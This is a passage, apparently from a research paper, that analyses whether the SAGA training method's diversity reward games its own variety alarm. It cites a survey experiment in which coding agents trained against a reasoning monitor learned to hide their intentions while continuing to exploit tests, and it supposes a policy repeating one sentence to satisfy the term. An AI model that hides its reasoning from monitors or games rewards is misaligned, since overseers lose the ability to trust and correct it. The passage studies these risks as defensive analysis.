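In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a detector becomes an optimization target once it guides training. In one experiment they describe, a monitor read the written reasoning of coding agents and detected exploitation well. After the monitor's verdict became part of the training objective, the agents learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions and kept exploiting the tests. Early stopping should put less pressure on a detector than a penalty does,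 because it only chooses among checkpoints and does not shape every update.

SAGA's reward includes a detector's score, because its diversity term uses the same ratio that the variety alarm checks. Over one pass, the ratio rose from 0.840 to 0.912 in Icelandic and from 0.900 to 0.929 in Norwegian, so the alarm had little chance of going off. The pressure on the ratio is mild, at least in Danish, where a fall of 0.10 lowers a continuation's reward by only 0.01 points. The term can contribute at most 0.10, and the filter requires the rewards of the two continuations in a pair to differ by at least 0.15, so the term can't get a pair through unless the parser's scores differ too.

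Even so, a policy could satisfy the term by answering every prompt with the same internally varied sentence, much as PPO's stock replies on Reddit scored well on word rarity. Distinct-2 pooled over all 200 check prompts would detect this repetition, as long as it was not part of the reward.
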